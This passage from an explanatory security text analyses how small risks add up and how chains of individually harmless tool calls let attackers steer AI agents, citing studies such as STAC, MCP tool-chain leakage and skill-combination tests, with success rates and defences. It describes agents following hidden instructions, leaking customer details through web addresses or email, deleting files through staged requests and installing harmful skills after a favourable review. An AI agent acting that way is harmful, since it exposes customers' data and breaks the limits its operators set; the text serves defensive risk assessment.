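The analyst now has twelve items to study separately, and single controls cover the paths she ranked low. That ranking could mislead her if many small risks add up to a large one, or if several harmless steps join into a harmful chain. For example, the order tool ranked sixth of the support assistant's seven sinks because the private details it retrieves do no damage while they stay in the conversation. But if the assistant then opens a web address containing those details, it sends them to a stranger. Adding up risk scores wouldn't reveal this chain, since a harmless step scores close to zero.

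### How small risks add up

Suppose the analyst sets aside twenty paths, each with a 2 per cent chance of causing harm in a given year. If the paths are independent, the chance that at least one causes harm that year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to skills, packages of instructions and code that people install to give an agent new abilities. It replaces the 2 per cent with the average risk across paths. Each path's risk is r = a × q, where a is the chance that the agent takes the path and q is the chance that the path then leads to harm. With n skills, the number of chains of length k can grow roughly as nᵏ, so long chains may matter as a group even if each one is very unlikely.

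Xie and colleagues present the formula as an approximation and don't claim that real failures are independent. All the support assistant's paths run through the same model, so a wording that works in an attachment may also work on a web page. The chance of harm lies between 2 per cent, if the twenty paths always succeed or fail together, and 40 per cent, if no two ever succeed in the same year.

The average loss is easier to work out because it doesn't depend on how the paths are related. If each success costs the shop £500, the twenty paths cost an average of 20 × 0.02 × £500 = £200 a year. But if the paths always succeed or fail together, the shop loses nothing in most years and £10,000 in about one year in fifty. A small business might need to plan for the £10,000 loss even if it could afford £200 a year.

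### What scoring by the easiest path leaves out

MATRA rates each of the attacker's objectives by its most likely route, so adding equally likely routes doesn't change the rating. If a system had four ways to get data out, each with a 30 per cent chance of working, MATRA would rate them the same as one. But an attacker who tried all four would have a 76 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁴), if the routes were independent. The attacker could put instructions for all four in hidden text in one attachment.

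The rule can also overstate likelihood. When an attack requires two objectives, MATRA uses the likelihood of the less likely one. If each has a 30 per cent chance and they are independent, both succeed only 9 per cent of the time, but the rule uses 30 per cent. The two errors may partly cancel out, but they wouldn't in the OpenClaw example, where steering the model is almost certain to work and nearly all the uncertainty is about getting the data out.

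Van hamme and colleagues offer a second measure, the full attack surface, to account for extra routes. It considers the total exposure across every feasible route and is meant to catch cases where several similar routes together create a serious risk, although none stands out. If two scenarios have the same rating but one has a single route and the other has ten, the analyst has a reason to look more closely at the one with ten.

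They acknowledge that this is only a partial remedy and leave a formal way of combining uncertain ratings to future work. A simple count of routes could also mislead, because ten routes that almost never work may be less dangerous than one that usually does.

### How nuclear engineers leave out small risks

Engineers who assess nuclear reactors have to leave out small risks without losing track of their total. In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), they work out which combinations of failures could damage the reactor's core and estimate how often each would occur. For rare events, the total frequency is close to the sum:

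F ≈ f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

A large plant has too many combinations to include, so the engineers drop those below a cutoff. They then lower the cutoff and recalculate the total. If the total barely changes, the dropped combinations probably don't matter much. The figures below are invented.

| Cutoff per year | Combinations kept | Total per year | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 800 | 2.00 in 100,000 | |
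| 1 in 10 billion | 6,000 | 2.08 in 100,000 | 4% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 12,000 | 2.09 in 100,000 | 0.5% |

The last step doubles the number of combinations but raises the total by only half a per cent, so the engineers could reasonably stop there. They wouldn't have learned this from the size of the cutoff alone, because in the step before, thousands of combinations, each below one in a billion, together added 4 per cent.

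Engineers may also leave out a whole hazard, such as a particular kind of storm. For older US nuclear plants, the usual threshold for doing so is a core damage frequency below one in a million per year. That is 1 per cent of one in 10,000 per year, the total frequency at which a plant can still make certain voluntary changes based on its risk assessment. Omitting one such hazard therefore makes little difference, but a hundred hazards just below the threshold would add up to almost one in 10,000 per year.

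The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* describes one way to establish that a probabilistic risk assessment is good enough for a regulatory decision. NRC staff can then focus on its key assumptions and the areas that concerned peer reviewers, instead of reviewing the whole assessment in depth. A stable total can still be wrong if the frequencies used to calculate it are wrong. A separate report, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), covers the uncertainty in the estimates.

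### What carries over to AI agents

The shop's analyst could use the same check for ordinary mistakes. Suppose she sets aside every type of mistake that costs less than £50 a year on average. She could then estimate the total cost of the types that fall between £5 and £50. Three such types would add at most £150 a year, but three hundred would add at least £1,500, which would mean her cutoff was too high.

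For this to work, the average risk per path has to fall faster than the number of paths grows. Each extra tool call multiplies the number of paths through the support assistant by six. Six-call paths therefore add less total risk than five-call paths only if the average six-call path carries less than a sixth of the risk of the average five-call path, and nobody has measured whether it does.

Nuclear engineers also allow for common causes of failure, such as a maintenance error that disables several pumps at once. Every path through an agent relies on the same language model, so the analyst shouldn't assume that attacks on twenty paths would succeed or fail independently.

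The method is much less suitable for attacks, because an attacker can look for the paths an analyst ignored, whereas a pipe's chance of corroding doesn't depend on which pipes the engineers left out of their analysis. Past frequency can also be a poor reason to drop a path, since one that nobody uses this year may become the most popular next year, after someone publishes a working example.

The failure rates are also uncertain, partly because of the untested safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues counted. Baek and colleagues found that studies of attacks on agents use different measures of success and seldom test defences against attackers who adapt, so their results are hard to compare. An analyst who multiplied such rates and applied a cutoff of one in a million would be relying on more precision than the measurements provide.

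A cutoff for attacks should therefore depend on harm, as it did for output filters, but the shop has to count the harm a whole group of paths could cause if attackers used every one of them. For ordinary mistakes, it can base the cutoff on how often they happen.

### Chains of innocuous tool calls

No cutoff helps with a chain whose steps are dangerous only in combination. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) state in *Runaway Reaction* that every skill in a safe combination is itself safe, but that safe skills don't guarantee a safe combination.

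In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) tested how often attackers could exploit such chains. In one example, a user asks an agent to make a compressed copy of an important document, then delete the original as a duplicate, and later clear out old compressed files. Each request seems routine, but together they delete both the original and the copy.

The researchers used language models to invent chains of two to six tool calls and to check that each chain could run in simulated settings such as banking and office work. They tested the resulting 483 cases on agents built on eight models. The attacker had up to three attempts at the final request and could reword it after each reply. On average, attacks succeeded in 80.0 per cent of cases after the first attempt and 91.2 per cent after the third. The agents explicitly refused less than 4 per cent of the time.

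The chain was responsible for only part of this success. On a subset of 390 cases, the full method succeeded 95.1 per cent of the time, while a single request for the final step alone succeeded 72.8 per cent of the time. The researchers also gave the agents a made-up record of a conversation in which the earlier steps had already happened, instead of having the agents carry them out. A real attacker could do this only with unusual access, such as a hijacked account.

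The 91.2 per cent figure may also be high for other reasons. The simulated attacker was the agent's own user and knew all its tools and data. GPT-4.1 planned the attacks and also judged whether they had worked, without human checks. GPT-4.1 was also among the most capable models tested, and newer ones may resist better. In a more realistic test with GPT-4.1 and real file and browser tools, the attacker saw only descriptions of the tools. The success rate on 32 tasks was 35.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for an attacker who improvised without a prepared chain.

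Li and colleagues also tested defences that add text to the agent's standing instructions. The table shows the attack success rate against GPT-4.1 across all 483 cases.

| Defence | After one attempt | After three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Spotlighting | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| Warning about ten common failures | 85.1% | 93.2% |
| Summarising what the user seems to want overall | 79.3% | 87.0% |
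| Weighing harms and benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| Lessons from earlier attacks (ToolShield) | 68.5% | 78.1% |

Weighing harms and benefits was the most effective defence at first, but most of its advantage was gone by the third attempt. ToolShield remained effective for longer, perhaps because its lessons came from attacks in the same settings. On three other models, attacks still succeeded 74.3 to 92.5 per cent of the time against the defences other than ToolShield.

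Attackers who knew the exact text of a defence did 7 to 10 percentage points worse than those who didn't. Li and colleagues explain that the informed attackers alerted the agent by arguing openly against the defence, instead of letting the conversation lead naturally to the last step. The result probably reflects a weakness in this automated attacker more than a benefit of secrecy, since adaptive attacks did well in the tests by Nasr and colleagues.

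All these defences depend on the model detecting the danger. The experiment didn't test limits outside the model, such as a rule that deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days. That rule would have made the housekeeping example harmless even if no one recognised the chain.

### Combinations in public collections of tools

Li and colleagues designed their chains, so their results don't show how often ordinary tools can form one. In *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), Zhao, Hou and colleagues examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools. They looked for the three capabilities in Willison's lethal trifecta (taking in outside text, reading private data and sending data out). After tests and manual checks, they found that 1,062 tools (8.7 per cent) had at least one of them.

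Only two servers offered all three capabilities, so someone checking servers one at a time would have found that almost none could steal data alone. But people connect an agent to several servers. Five servers chosen at random from this collection would have roughly a 5 per cent chance of having all three capabilities between them, and ten would have about a 20 per cent chance. Real users don't choose at random, and someone who wants an agent to read web pages, files and email would have all three from the start.

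Zhao and colleagues built ten chains from popular tools and tried each one ten times, with the agent set to act without asking for approval. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 trials succeeded, with between zero and eight successes per chain. Chains worked more often when their tools had related purposes, and the chain that never worked combined web pages, work plans and a music collection. The analyst might therefore prioritise tools that people normally use together, although a chain that failed ten times could still succeed with better wording.

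The researchers also tried one common chain on several models. It failed in all 75 trials on both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but worked in 45 of 60 on DeepSeek R1 and 53 of 75 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the trials were independent, zero successes in 75 would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4 per cent.

Two studies of skills found similar differences between models. Xie and colleagues paired a skill that only finds things, such as a list of files, with one that acts on them. They ran 150 cases five times each on nine models and counted a success only if the second skill acted on something the first had found. Harm never occurred with the first skill alone and occurred in 1.4 per cent of trials with the second alone. With both skills, it occurred in an average of 33.6 per cent of trials, even though the instructions didn't tell the agent to form a harmful chain.

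The results behind that average range from zero for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V4. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the pair was no more dangerous than the second skill alone.

One tool can also make another seem trustworthy. In a test with five models and 401 trials per condition, Xie and colleagues had one skill give a favourable security review before the agent decided whether to install a harmful skill. With the review, the average installation rate rose from 1.1 to 83.9 per cent. At the shop, a scanner that reported no viruses in the warranty form might make the assistant more willing to follow the form's hidden instructions.

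*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measures how common dangerous pairs are. The researchers checked 1,520 public skills against ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data out. The 651 skills that passed on their own form 211,575 pairs. Software designed to flag too many pairs rather than too few flagged 22.25 per cent of them. People then audited 200 of the matches between a pair and a forbidden combination, and the results implied that only about 18 per cent of all matches were real risks. With a further assumption about how the matches overlap, the researchers estimate that about 8,600 pairs, or 4 per cent of the total, are risky.

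A risky pair of skills doesn't always lead to an attack. Given direct requests to download and run a suspicious program, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to download it in all 39 trials and to run it in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after downloading, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In another test, Wang and colleagues kept the request the same and changed only the installed skills. The model complied most often, in 17 of 18 trials, when it had no skills installed. They conclude that whether an agent does what its combined skills allow depends on the model.

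A shop can't easily predict how the model would help combine low-ranked paths, because that may change with the next update. The shop can more easily check which capabilities are available, so they are a better basis for ranking.

### Ranking combinations and capping their total

The support assistant's six tools form 15 pairs. If the analyst spends ten minutes on each pair, the work takes two and a half hours and leaves about 67 minutes for each of her twelve items. For each pair, she asks what an attacker could do with both tools that they couldn't do with either one alone. The table shows some of the answers, ranked by the worst harm possible with the refund limits in place.

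| Combination | What the pair adds | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Look up order, then send email | A stranger receives a customer's details | High |
| Look up order, then open web page | The same details leave inside a web address | High |
| Look up order, then write to memory | One customer's details turn up in another's conversation | High |
| Open web page, then write to memory | Text from an outside site influences later conversations | High |
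| Write to memory, then issue refund | A false note prompts refunds for weeks | Medium |
| Read help page, then issue refund | Very little | Low |

The order tool appears in three of the four high-priority rows, despite its low rank as a sink. The controls at the exits still stop the details from leaving, so the order tool doesn't need three controls of its own. But the table shows that those exits need testing after an order lookup, because a test in a conversation with no private data could pass even if the controls fail to stop such data.

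Checking only pairs can miss a harmful chain that needs three tools. The six tools form 20 groups of three, and the analyst can limit the check to groups that bring in outside text, reach something valuable, and send it out or change it.

For risks that add up, the shop can cap the total for a whole class. Suppose email and the web page tool can each send data to ten unfamiliar addresses a day before an employee has to step in, so together they allow twenty. If ordinary code keeps one count for both, the total stays at ten, however many paths lead to either tool and whether or not the analyst has listed them. However, an attacker could use up the allowance on purpose, and honest customers would then have to wait for an employee.

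The shop also needs to repeat the ranking when it adds a tool. A seventh tool creates six new pairs, which take about an hour to assess at ten minutes each. If the new tool changes delivery addresses, someone judging it alone might see little more than a way to correct typing errors. But an attacker could use the order lookup to find an expensive parcel that hasn't left the warehouse, then use the new tool to redirect it.

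Software can do a first pass. Wang and colleagues built a checker that compares a new skill with the installed ones in less than a millisecond. It checks only for their ten forbidden combinations, and most of its matches are false alarms, so someone still has to review them.

Switching to a new model is another reason to repeat the tests, even if the tools stay the same. In Xie and colleagues' tests, harmful chains succeeded 4.4 per cent of the time with GPT-5.4 and 48.1 per cent with GPT-5.5. A shop relying on tests of its tool combinations with the older model would have badly underestimated the risk after upgrading.
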